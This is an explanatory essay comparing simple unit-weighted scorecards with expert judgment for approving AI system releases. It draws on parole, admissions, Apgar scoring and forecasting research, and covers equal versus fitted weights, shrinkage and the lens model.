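# Scorecards for approving AI deployments: simple indicators compared with expert judgment

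## What a deployment scorecard is and where the idea comes from

A deployment scorecard is a fixed rule for deciding whether to release an AI system. It converts a few measurements into points, adds them, and compares the total with a cut-off. The alternative is for a person or committee to read the same evidence and use their own judgment. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s, mostly in decisions about parolees, students and patients, and most of the evidence about scorecards comes from that work.

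Suppose a company has tested a new version of its customer-service assistant and has four results: the share of customer questions it answered correctly, the share of dangerous requests it refused, how often it made up facts, and how often testers tricked it into ignoring its instructions. Five managers read the reports, talk for an hour and agree to release it. Most of them were impressed by its accuracy, and the one who worried about the tricks didn't press the point.

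Now take the same results and a scorecard. A clerk converts each result to a scale from 1 to 5 on which 5 is always good, so that a low rate of made-up facts earns a high mark. The marks are 4, 5, 3 and 1, which add up to 13. The company settled its cut-offs beforehand: release at 15 or more, release with restrictions from 11 to 14, hold back at 10 or below. The assistant goes out with restrictions. (The choice among those options is the deployment approval.)

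The managers and the clerk disagree, but the company can make only one decision. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, make this point against people who say they use both methods. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee, using the same facts, predicts that he will do badly, the school still has to admit him or turn him away, so it helps to know which method is right more often.

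### The vocabulary

The four test results are *indicators*, quantities that the company measures before the decision in order to predict what happens after it. The *outcome* (psychologists say "criterion") is what the company wants to predict, such as the number of serious complaints in the first three months. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) makes naming the outcome the first step in building a scorecard, because people often skip it. An employer may want only someone who does the job well, or may also want a friendly colleague, and those aims can call for different indicators.

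The clerk used *unit weights*, which means every indicator counts the same once all of them are on a common scale and scored so that higher is better. Without a common scale, a rating out of 5 would hardly count when added to a test score out of 100.

*Fitted weights* come from past cases. The company would run a regression on earlier releases whose complaints it has already counted. This statistical procedure finds the multipliers that would have predicted those complaints best. It might give resistance to tricks three times the weight of accuracy. Experts can also set weights by hand. Meijer and colleagues give an example with five invented candidates for a management job, each with four marks. Doubling the weight of the ability test and the interview swaps the candidates ranked third and fourth and leaves the others in place.

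The managers in the meeting use *expert judgment*, meaning they weigh the evidence in their heads without a fixed rule. By Meijer and colleagues' definition, this is still expert judgment even when the experts write out careful reasons.

*Validity* measures how well predictions did. It is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when they have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. If releases with good totals mostly drew few complaints, but with many exceptions, the validity might be 0.4.

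*AUC* ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. If the release that went wrong had the higher score in eight out of ten such pairs, the AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. If a company gives each of forty releases a 10% chance of a serious incident, about four should have one. A forecaster can have a good AUC but poor calibration, because halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the forecasts far too optimistic. A bare total such as 13 has no calibration until someone attaches a probability to it. Open Risk Manual's *Expert Scorecards*, an entry on the scorecards that lenders use to accept or refuse clients, gives the same warning and mentions that lenders sometimes add a table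 converting scores into probabilities of default.

### Why a rule needs fresh cases

All of these figures make a rule look better than it is if they are calculated from the cases used to build it. A regression fits its weights to chance patterns in its sample as well as real ones. With ten past releases and ten indicators, it can usually reproduce all ten outcomes exactly, even if the indicators are random numbers, and it will then be useless for predicting the eleventh.

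The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a milder example in his 1954 book on the subject, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Skilled readers of case files rated several factors from first interviews, and a crude index of those ratings correlated at .62 with later ratings of each case's progress. The correlation fell to .52 on 47 new cases.

This is less of a problem with unit weights, because nobody estimated them. But somebody still chose the indicators and decided which direction counts as good. If they did so by looking at the same cases used to test the scorecard, it will still look somewhat more accurate than it is.

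### Collecting information and combining it

Arguments about scorecards often treat two jobs as one. The first is collecting information and coding it in a usable form, and the second is combining it into a prediction. Comparisons between experts and formulas are about the second job. An expert can collect all the information, and a formula can then add up what the expert found.

People sometimes object that tests miss what an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) would notice. This is a good reason to include the red-teamer's rating as an indicator on the scorecard, but it doesn't settle whether a person or a formula should combine the indicators.

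Grove and Meehl describe a rather extreme case from 1941, in which a researcher named Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. The items came from psychiatric examinations and social histories, and some were very loose, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman set the weights by judgment, guided by earlier studies. The scale was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve. The psychiatric staff, who made their forecasts together in conference, were right for 52% and 49%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the way staff later rated the outcomes helped the psychiatrists, in which case the true gap would be wider.

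Meehl's case readers are an even clearer example, because the same people made both the ratings and the forecasts. Their ratings were good enough for a crude formula to make valid predictions. When they made forecasts themselves from the same interviews, the forecasts had no validity and the readers did not agree with one another.

A scorecard can also include the committee's overall impression. Meijer and colleagues treat this impression as another score, and report that adding it generally neither improves nor harms decisions unless it is given a heavy weight.

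### From the parole board to the delivery room

In the late 1920s, the Illinois parole board decided cases by what its chairman called "the net collected judgment of the ten men" (quoted in Harcourt, 2003, *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*). The board looked at a prisoner's history, schooling, attitude and habits, and talked to him several times before deciding.

The idea of adding items together had come up a few years earlier, in a disagreement that Monachesi (1950) recounts in *American Studies in the Prediction of Recidivism*. In 1923 S. B. Warner examined about 60 items in the records of 680 reformatory inmates and concluded that almost none of them distinguished the men who kept parole from those who broke it. Hornell Hart replied the same year that items that predict little individually may still predict well when added together.

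In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess used a points system to predict parole violations among 3,000 men from three Illinois prisons. He used 21 factors, including work record, type of offence and the nationality of the man's father, and gave a man one point for each factor on which he belonged to a group with a below-average violation rate. At Joliet prison, 28.4% of all paroled men broke parole, compared with 12.2% of those with a record of regular work, so regular work earned a point. Casual work earned no point because 30.3% of casual workers broke parole. The violation rate at Joliet was 76% among men with 2 to 4 points and 1.5% among those with 16 to 21. Burgess's counts for Joliet work out to an AUC of about 0.79.

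Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts, and Meehl's book includes the results for two of them. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the points system, but their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. They also left an unknown number of men undecided, while everyone got a forecast under the points system.

Sources disagree about whether this comparison was fair. Grove and Meehl think the points had almost no unfair advantage, because the sample was large and, by their account, experts had already agreed on which factors were favourable. Monachesi says Burgess assigned the points by looking at the violation rates of the same men, and Harcourt's account is closer to this. If they are right, Burgess set the points knowing the outcomes, which the psychiatrists presumably did not know. With a thousand men from each prison,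 this advantage may be small for broad categories but could be large for narrow ones. Among men whom the files classed as hobos, 14.3% broke parole after leaving Pontiac and 70.5% after leaving Joliet, so a point based on the rate at one prison would have been a mistake at the other.

Illinois began using a version of the score in 1932 and 1933 and hired a "Sociologist and Actuary" to run it. Harcourt reports that only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions by 1961, and that wider acceptance came in the 1970s.

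Monachesi objected that Burgess gave strong and weak factors the same one point, and that several factors, such as work history and "social type", may have measured the same thing twice. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck addressed the first objection in 1930 by giving more weight to factors more closely tied to reoffending. But when George Vold and Monachesi each tried both equal and unequal weights, the scores were distributed in much the same way. In 1979, Robyn Dawes made the general case for equal weights.

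Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gathered such comparisons and turned them into a dispute about expertise in general. He counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict one is about which qualify, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Grove and Meehl later rescored the exception as a tie after a statistical correction. In one of the studies, Theodore Sarbin compared predictions of first-term grades for 162 students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counselors had both numbers plus an interview, a personality inventory and other information. Among men, the equation's predictions correlated .45 with grades and the counselors' .35. Among women, the correlations were .70 and .69. In 1954 Meehl saw no significant difference between the two methods. By 1996 he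 and Grove called the men's result a significant win for the equation, but with only 73 men, his earlier interpretation seems safer.

Meehl was also more careful in 1954 than his reputation suggests, and he thought it was too early for a sweeping conclusion. Nearly all the studies he had were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. He knew little about how skilled the experts were, and some of the equations had never been tested on new cases. Later meta-analyses pooled many more studies and mostly found the same result as the early ones.

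The best-known scorecard with unit weights comes from medicine. *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant* (Apgar, 1953) introduced it as a way to compare the condition of babies after different kinds of delivery and anaesthesia. Virginia Apgar, an anaesthesiologist at Columbia University, listed the objective signs of a newborn's condition and kept five that staff could check easily without interfering with care: heart rate, breathing, reflex response, muscle tone and colour. Sixty seconds after birth, an observer scores each sign 0, 1 or 2 and adds up the scores. Apgar gave heart rate and colour the same maximum of two points, even though she thought heart rate was the most important sign and colour by far the least satisfactory, since colour depends directly on heart rate and breathing.

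| Score | Infants | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 65 | 9 (14%) |
| 3–7 | 182 | 2 (1.1%) |
| 8–10 | 772 | 1 (0.13%) |

These bands give an AUC of about 0.90, but that figure is somewhat suspect because it rests on only 12 deaths and Apgar drew the bands after seeing the data. In *Evaluation of the Newborn Infant* (1958), she and her colleagues reported scores for more than 15,000 infants at the same hospital and again found that the score predicted their health.

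Delivery rooms around the world still use the Apgar score, according to Ray, Haines and Grell (2024), in *Virginia Apgar (1909-1974)*. In *The Apgar Score* (2015), the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists warn against using it to predict whether an individual baby will die or suffer neurological damage. A score can have a high AUC and still be a poor predictor of individual deaths. In Apgar's lowest band, 56 of the 65 infants survived. The score also doesn't determine whether to begin resuscitation, because staff must start before the one-minute score exists, according to the committee behind the statement, quoted in Healio (2015). The most familiar example of a simple scorecard therefore has a narrower use than people tend to assume. It is mainly a way of reporting a baby's condition and response to treatment, and isn't used to approve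 anything.

### When the case is an AI system

None of these studies was about an AI system, so applying their findings to AI releases relies on an analogy, which is weak in places.

The most obvious problem is that AI developers have too few cases. Burgess had data on 3,000 men. Grove and Meehl say that a clinic can check how well its predictions do once "a few hundred cases" have accumulated, but a developer with ten major releases a year would need thirty years to reach three hundred. Developers could pool their releases, but only if they measured the same indicators and the same outcomes. Otherwise, they will mostly have too little data to fit weights, and a card for AI releases will have unit weights or weights that experts chose. Open Risk Manual notes that where lenders lack data, a scorecard may be the only way to record an expert's best estimate. That is a respectable use, although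 the estimate is not a tested prediction.

AI systems also change quickly. Monachesi said that Burgess's table holds for future prisoners if the conditions of parole stay the same. A newborn's heart works as it did in 1953, but next year's AI system may have different abilities and training, and its developers may have trained it with the tests in mind. A mark of 4 may therefore not mean what it meant this year.

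Outcome data for AI deployments is also hard to get. The state records parole violations and hospitals record deaths, but a user who follows bad advice from an assistant may never tell the developer. Serious accidents may also be too rare to learn from. If one release in fifty leads to a serious accident, a company with thirty releases will more likely than not have seen none. A system that the company holds back has no deployment outcome, just as 80 of Warner's 680 men had no parole record because they were never paroled.

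Meijer and colleagues, following the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, argue that people develop reliable intuition only when they have good cues and a chance to learn from results. In hiring, feedback is often missing, late or incomplete. A release committee that sees a few systems a year and hears little about what happened to them is probably no better able to develop that intuition.

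## Why equal weights predict well, and when they fail

A developer with few past releases may have to settle for equal weights. Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that these are often a reasonable substitute for weights learned from data. When past cases are few, equal weights can predict new cases better than fitted weights do, and in his examples they also predicted better than the average expert.

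### The Oregon admissions study

Dawes's main example comes from the psychology department at the University of Oregon. In spring 1969 the faculty rated 111 graduate students on a five-point scale, from outstanding down to having dropped out in academic difficulty. Dawes had three facts from each application: the student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (a standard admissions test), their undergraduate grade average, and the selectivity of their college on a scale from 1 to 6.

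He put the three on a common scale and added them up. The sum correlated .48 with the faculty's ratings. When he fitted weights on half the students and tried them on the rest, the correlation was .38. The ratings the admissions committee gave when it chose the students correlated .19 with the faculty's.

The committee's figure is the least reliable of the three. It covers only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee's rating scale changed slightly from year to year. With 23 students, a correlation of .19 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.24 to .56, which includes .48. The committee had also used those ratings to choose the students, so the applicants it rated lowest never enrolled. Excluding one end of a scale usually lowers its correlation with other measures, and here it probably lowered the correlation for the committee's ratings more than for grades and test scores.

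### Five comparisons

The case for equal weights therefore needs more evidence than the Oregon study. Dawes listed that study alongside four other comparisons, all of which he and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, had summarised in 1974. The figures are validities.

| Prediction | Cases | People | Model of the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights for the sample |
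|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 90 students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | the same 90 | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | artificial | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | none | .97 |

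The "model of the people" is a regression that finds the weights that best reproduce each judge's own predictions, then applies them the same way in every case. For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets per study and fixed only the sign of each weight, so that every indicator counted in the right direction. On average, the random sets predicted about as well as the models of the judges. The judges' knowledge of the indicators' relative importance therefore added little to knowing the direction of each one.

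Equal weights predicted better than fitted weights in three rows, but two of those rows use the same 90 Illinois students and differ only in who made the predictions, so there are only two separate cases, both with small samples. In the row with the most data, where the task was to predict a later diagnosis from 11 scores on a personality inventory, equal weights did clearly worse, .34 to .46. With 78 patients for every score, regression could estimate real differences between the scores that equal weights leave out. Even so, only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists in that study did better than equal weights, and none did better than regression.

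The ellipse study is a special case because the experimenters invented a value for each ellipse based on its size, eccentricity and greyness, and people learned to estimate that value with feedback after every trial. We can learn about arithmetic from the result, but little about experts.

Dawes also used equal weights to predict marital happiness. His rule was the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. Among 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they made love. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, points out that choosing the indicators for such a rule takes a lot of expertise. An equally simple rule based on irrelevant indicators would not have worked.

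### The validity of a sum

We can calculate how well an equally weighted sum of indicators predicts the outcome. If we scale each indicator and the outcome to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each indicator's covariance with the outcome equals its validity. Covariances add, so the covariance of the sum of k indicators with the outcome is the total of their validities, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k.

The variance of the sum has two parts. Each indicator contributes its own variance of 1, which makes k. Each indicator also varies together with the k − 1 others, and these shared parts come to k(k − 1) times the mean intercorrelation, r̄. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the outcome's is 1, so:

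**Validity of the sum = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / √(k + k(k − 1)r̄)**

Dawes derives the same result in a footnote, and it explains why several mediocre indicators can make a decent scorecard. Four indicators that each have a validity of .3 and correlate .2 with one another give a sum with a validity of .47. If they correlate .8, the sum reaches only .33, hardly better than any one of them. Adding more indicators of the same kind can't raise the validity above .3/√r̄, where r̄ is the average correlation between indicators. That limit is .67 when they correlate .2 and .34 when they correlate .8. A company gains much more from a fifth test that measures something new than from ten tests of the same ability.

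### The flat maximum

The customer-service assistant's scorecard had four indicators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resistance to tricks has a validity of .5, accuracy .3, and refusing dangerous requests and avoiding made-up facts .2 each, and that every pair of indicators has a correlation of .2. The validity of the equally weighted sum is the total of the four validities, 1.2, divided by the square root of 4 + 12 × .2, which is 2.53. The result is .474.

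The ideal weights for these numbers, in the ratio 7:3:1:1, give resistance to tricks seven times the weight of avoiding made-up facts and produce a validity of .548. Equal weights still achieve 87% of that validity.

The ideally weighted total contains everything a weighted sum of these indicators can predict, because the rest of the outcome is uncorrelated with all four. The validity of a total with any other weights is therefore the ideal total's validity multiplied by the correlation between the two totals. Here the ideal validity is .548 and the correlation is .866, so the other total's validity is .548 × .866 = .474. Two totals made of the same positively correlated parts tend to correlate highly, even when their weights are very different.

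Decision researchers call this a "flat maximum" because validity barely changes near the best weights. In Dawes's example, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate .80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, even though each total doubles a different variable. If X and Y correlate .5, the totals correlate .93.

Even with a flat maximum, the choice of weights can change individual decisions. If the totals follow a normal distribution and the company approves the higher-scoring half of its systems, a correlation of .866 between the equally weighted and ideally weighted totals means that the two sets of weights lead to different verdicts on one system in six. Many of these systems will score near the cutoff, and the ideal weights will misjudge some of them too, since their validity is only .548. But a developer whose system falls just below it has a reasonable interest in how the company chose the weights.

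### How many past cases fitted weights need

In practice a company has to estimate the ideal weights, and errors in its estimates lower the scorecard's validity. Whether fitted weights predict better than equal ones therefore depends on how many past cases the company has to fit them to.

The statistician Michael Browne published a formula for this in 1975, which Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, print in an appendix. N is the number of past cases, p the number of indicators, and ρ the validity of the ideal weights:

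**Expected squared validity on new cases = ((N − p − 3)ρ⁴ + ρ²) / ((N − 2p − 2)ρ² + p)**

For the assistant's card, p is 4 and ρ² is .30, so the formula reduces to (.09N − .33) / (.3N + 1). Equal weights have a squared validity of .225 whatever the number of cases. The formula gives the same value when N is just under 25.

If the validities are instead .4, .3, .3 and .2, they still total 1.2, so equal weights still give .474. But the ideal weights are now 5:3:3:1, with a validity of .50, which leaves less room for regression to improve on equal weights. Fitted weights don't match equal weights until N reaches 84. The table gives approximate validities on new cases and labels the two cards by their validities.

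| Past cases | Fitted weights (.5, .3, .2, .2) | Fitted weights (.4, .3, .3, .2) | Equal weights, either card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | .43 | .38 | .47 |
| 25 | .48 | .42 | .47 |
| 50 | .51 | .46 | .47 |
| 84 | .53 | .47 | .47 |
| 200 | .54 | .49 | .47 |

Dawes's rule of thumb, based on earlier simulations, is that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per indicator to beat equal weights on new cases, which means 60 to 80 cases for four indicators. The card that needs 84 cases is slightly above this range, and the card that needs 25 is at less than half its lower end. The rule is a sensible default, but the true number depends on how unequal the ideal weights are, and a company can't know that without the data it lacks. At ten major releases a year, collecting 25 cases would take two and a half years, and collecting 84 would take more than eight.

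The same formula casts some doubt on the Oregon result. For three indicators with weights fitted on about 55 students, it predicts a validity of around .50 on new cases, well above the .38 that Dawes found. With so few students in the other half, chance could easily shift a correlation by .10, so the study probably exaggerates how much fitting the weights reduced validity.

Larger bodies of data do show the loss. Across five hiring samples in which the outcome was promotion, Kuncel and colleagues found that formulas had an average validity of .50 before correction for overfitting and an estimated .36 on new samples, the same as the experts' average. For college grades, the formulas' average fell only from .59 to .56.

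Browne's formula also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) rightly separates the problem of estimation error from that of unfamiliar conditions. Equal weights reduce estimation error, but research on them hasn't established that they hold up better in unfamiliar conditions.

### Where equal weights go wrong

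**Only one indicator predicts well.** Suppose the four validities are .6, .05, .05 and .05, again with intercorrelations of .2. The equally weighted sum has a validity of about .30, half that of the best indicator alone, because it gives the three weak indicators as much weight as the strong one. Ideal weights would add only .01 to the best indicator's validity.

In a milder version of this problem, which is easy to miss, an equally weighted sum predicts less well than its best indicator alone. On the assistant's card, resistance to tricks has a validity of .50 by itself, while the sum of all four indicators has a validity of .474. When four indicators correlate .2 with one another, their equally weighted sum predicts better than the best one only if the validities of the other three total more than about one and a half times the best one's. Designers should therefore compare a card with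 its best single indicator as well as with expert judgment.

A single indicator can predict bankruptcy well. In a 1976 study, Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to say which 30 of 60 firms would fail within three years, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Regression models from other studies of the same task classified about 78% of new cases correctly. Dawes notes that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, achieved 80%.

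**The indicators conflict.** The flat maximum depends on indicators not being negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate −.5, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate only .50. At −.8 they don't correlate at all, so a case that does well under one set of weights is no more likely than any other to do well under the other. A scorecard with separate marks for caution and helpfulness could have this problem, because an assistant that refuses more dangerous requests might also refuse more harmless ones. Equal weights would then be a strong claim about how much helpfulness a company should give up for caution.

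Selection can create such negative correlations. A college that admits students on grades plus test scores will take some with poor grades because their scores are high, and some with poor scores because their grades are high. The correlation between grades and scores will therefore be lower among admitted students than among applicants. Dawes acknowledged this problem in studies of admissions. The same argument applies to AI systems that have already passed a scorecard, but nobody in this literature has tested it on them.

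**The meaning of one indicator depends on another.** A sum can still predict well with some interactions. Dawes's condition is that a higher mark on each indicator should point in the same direction whatever the other marks are. The ellipse experiment met this condition. The experimenters' formula multiplied the three features in pairs and added the products, and a plain sum of the features still correlated .97 with the result.

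In a simpler example, two independent weaknesses are each present in half of all systems, and an incident happens only when a system has both. The number of weaknesses in a system has a correlation of .82 with incidents. But suppose that caution prevents complaints in a medical assistant and causes them in an assistant for writing crime novels. If half the systems are of each kind, caution has no overall correlation with complaints, and no weighted sum of caution and product type will predict them usefully. The company needs separate scorecards for the two products, or an indicator that measures whether the level of caution suits the use.

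**Someone scores an indicator backwards.** If the company in the example mistakenly gives high marks for making up facts, the validity of its total falls from .474 to .40. If it reverses resistance to tricks, the best indicator, the validity falls to .10. Giving a weight the wrong sign can therefore remove most of the scorecard's validity, whereas getting its size wrong usually has little effect.

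When there are no outcomes to fit, software that chooses weights from the indicators alone can give some of them the wrong sign. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (Lau, 2026) shows how this can happen with principal component analysis, a common way of compressing several measures into one. In a trial of cash transfers in Ghana, researchers used it to combine six measures of social distancing and found a positive effect, significant at the 1% level. Part of the effect arose because the measure on which the transfers did worst had the most negative weight, so a bad result counted as a good one. When Lau required every weight to be zero or more and made no assumptions about which measures were better, the effect was smaller and no longer significant even at the 10% level. An equally weighted average of standardized measures avoids this problem, provided that researchers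 first code each measure so that higher values are better.

**The card counts the same thing twice.** Two near-identical indicators unintentionally double the weight of one underlying quality. If the company adds an exact copy of its measure of made-up facts, the validity of its total drops from .474 to .43. Copying the measure of resistance to tricks would raise it to .52, because that indicator is the best one and deserved more weight anyway. Double counting is harmful when it favours whatever is easiest to measure in several ways. This is a realistic worry for AI systems, since developers can easily run many tests of the same ability.

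One of Dawes's own prominent examples has this flaw. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Policymakers told the researchers Hammond and Adelman that they cared about stopping an attacker, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones and found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and carried less risk of injury. The city council accepted it.

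The ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, however, so harm in effect counted twice. Still, any sensible weights would have picked one of eight bullets, because every other bullet was inferior to one of those. The episode is good evidence that equal weights can settle a political dispute, but it doesn't test whether they predict well, because the researchers compared the bullets on expert ratings rather than on what happened after the police began to use them.

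### How general is the result?

The idea is older than Dawes's work. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the 1920s and quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford's 1936 verdict that "weighting is not worth the trouble." In the 1970s, researchers tried to establish exactly when this is true.

In 1975 Einhorn and Hogarth used algebra to study the problem, which others had studied with simulations. According to Dawes, the general answer depends on how predictable the outcome is, how the indicators correlate with one another, and the number of cases. For example, the two four-indicator cards have the same intercorrelations and the same validity under equal weights, but one needs more than three times as many cases as the other.

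Howard Wainer went further in 1976, in a paper subtitled "It don't make no nevermind." de Rooij and colleagues report that he thought equal weights were beneficial in almost any circumstances, while Pruzek and Frederick replied in 1978 that equal weights help only in very limited ones. Rozeboom (1979) then found that the premises of Wainer's theorem can hold only for three indicators or fewer. When indicators are uncorrelated, their squared weights add up to the share of the outcome's variance they explain, and with four such indicators Wainer's assumptions would make that share exceed 100%.

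The theorem's failure removes the strongest general argument that equal weights predict well in practice, but it doesn't refute that claim. How well they predict depends on the conditions, and Wainer's wording was too broad.

Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu (2010), in *A Constrained Linear Estimator for Multiple Regression*, treat an equally weighted sum as an ordinary regression with a single predictor, the sum itself. The regression then estimates only one number from the data, the scale of the prediction, instead of a separate weight for each indicator. This makes the estimate much more stable when there are few cases. However, the errors in the fixed weights remain no matter how many cases are added. The same analysis covers rules that use only one indicator, which are an extreme choice of fixed weights and work well when a single indicator dominates.

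### The same puzzle in economic forecasting

Economists ran into a version of this problem when they tried to combine forecasts. If several models predict inflation, an economist can take the plain average of the predictions or give more weight to the models that have been more accurate. The plain average is very hard to beat in practice, even though in theory the best weights can't do worse. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

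Suppose two unbiased forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600. A plain average has an error variance of 0.625, only 4% more. To beat the average, someone has to estimate the 60% weight to within about ten percentage points, which takes roughly two dozen past forecasts from each forecaster if the errors are normally distributed. If the forecasters' accuracy changes during that time, the estimate may never be good enough.

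*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) describes the same trade-off for forecasts of stock returns. Optimal weights minimise error in theory, but they have to be estimated from limited data, which makes them uncertain. Modern methods have reduced this problem without removing it. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two standard families of forecasting model, and the network beat a plain average of the two in about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) extends the theory from single-number forecasts to forecasts that give a probability distribution, and derives conditions under which equal weights are exactly optimal.

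The most extreme figure comes from investment. Harford cites a 2009 study by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal of the rule that splits money equally among all available assets. They estimated that, for a portfolio of 50 assets, an investor would need about 500 years of data before optimised weights reliably did better. That number doesn't apply to product releases, because asset returns are exceptionally noisy and a portfolio has different aims from a scorecard. But both problems involve estimating many weights, with little to gain from getting them right.

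### Between equal and fitted weights

A company can use its data without trusting them completely by starting from equal weights and moving part of the way towards the fitted ones. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

On the assistant's card, the weights halfway between equal and ideal are 5:3:2:2. They give a validity of .532, compared with .474 for equal weights and .548 for ideal ones. Because of the flat maximum, moving halfway to the ideal weights achieves nearly four fifths of the possible gain. When the company has only estimates of the ideal weights, moving partway also limits the damage from errors in those estimates.

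In 1978 the statistician Richard Darlington worked out how far to shrink a fitted weight towards zero in the simplest case, where there is only one indicator. As de Rooij and colleagues present it, the best multiplier for the weight is 1 / (1 + ((1 − r²)/r²)/(n − 3)), where r is the indicator's validity and n is the number of cases. If the validity is .3, a company with 30 past cases should keep about 73% of the fitted weight, and one with 300 should keep 97%. The multiplier is always below 1, so the ordinary regression estimate is never quite the best one for prediction. However, the formula requires the true validity, which the company also has to estimate.

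De Rooij and colleagues shrink the weights towards equal values rather than towards zero. They split the regression into the plain sum of the indicators and a set of corrections, which let an indicator count for more or less than its equal share. The method penalises only the corrections. A heavy penalty removes them all and leaves an equally weighted card, while no penalty gives ordinary regression. The analyst sets the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the weights on part of the data, testing them on the rest, and repeating this with different parts held out.

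Shrinking towards equal weights gave a lower prediction error than the usual methods on a questionnaire about how people handle their emotions, which has nine subscales that predict symptoms of depression. Higher scores on most subscales went with more depression, but higher scores on "positive reappraisal", the habit of finding something good in a bad event, went with less, so the plain sum had counted it in the wrong direction. Under a strong penalty, the corrections to the equal weights fell to zero for self-blame, rumination and several other subscales, but stayed negative for positive reappraisal. This is particularly useful for scorecards because shrinkage left the equal weights mostly unchanged and changed the one that was most clearly wrong. The test used a single dataset, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it beats the alternatives.

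Regression can also test whether equal weights are adequate for an existing scorecard. Widaman (2021) proposes this test for the indices that developmental psychologists use to count the risks in a child's life, which traditionally give each risk one point. The analyst checks whether the index predicts significantly worse than a regression that estimates a separate weight for each risk. With few cases, the test will rarely detect a difference, so passing it is only weak evidence that equal weights are adequate.

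For a company with very few past releases, Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking weights from published research on similar indicators or from the average opinion of several experts. There is much less of this research for AI releases than for hiring, where it goes back decades, but the flat maximum offers some protection when the experts' opinions are only roughly right. As outcomes accumulate, the company can use them to adjust the weights, a little at first and by more once it has several dozen cases.

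## Where expert judgment falls short and where it holds up

The managers in the release meeting have the same four test results as the clerk, plus years of experience. If their forecasts are still worse than the clerk's sum, something goes wrong between reading the results and giving a verdict. Psychologists study that step with the *lens model*, which Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s and Ledyard Tucker turned into an equation in 1964. The name comes from the idea that a judge sees the outcome only through the indicators, as if through a lens.

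### The lens model

Suppose one manager has rated fifty past releases after reading their four test results, and the company has since recorded how each release went. An analyst runs two regressions on those test results. One predicts what happened and the other predicts the manager's ratings. Together they give four quantities:

- **Predictability (Rₑ)** is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the indicators. No weighted sum can do better than this.
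- **Match (G)** is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 if the manager's weights are in the same proportions as the best ones.
- **Consistency (Rₛ)** is the correlation between the manager's actual ratings and the ratings that their usual weights would produce. It falls if the manager cares a lot about accuracy on Monday and very little on Thursday.
- **Unmodelled knowledge (C)** is the correlation between the parts that the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if releases that the manager marks down by more than their usual weights imply also go worse than the indicators suggest.

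The manager's validity follows from these four:

**Validity of the expert = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)**

The part before the plus sign is what the manager gets from weighing the indicators. The part after it comes from everything else, such as a pattern that a sum can't represent or a fact that isn't among the four results.

On the customer-service assistant's card, the best weights had a validity of .548, so Rₑ is .548. Suppose the manager weighs the four results about equally. Equally weighted totals correlate .866 with ideally weighted ones, so G is .866. With a consistency of .8 and no unmodelled knowledge (C = 0), the manager's validity is .866 × .548 × .8, or .38. The clerk, who adds up the marks with equal weights, gets .47. The manager uses the same weights but loses almost .10 by applying them inconsistently, and would need a C of about .19 to match the clerk.

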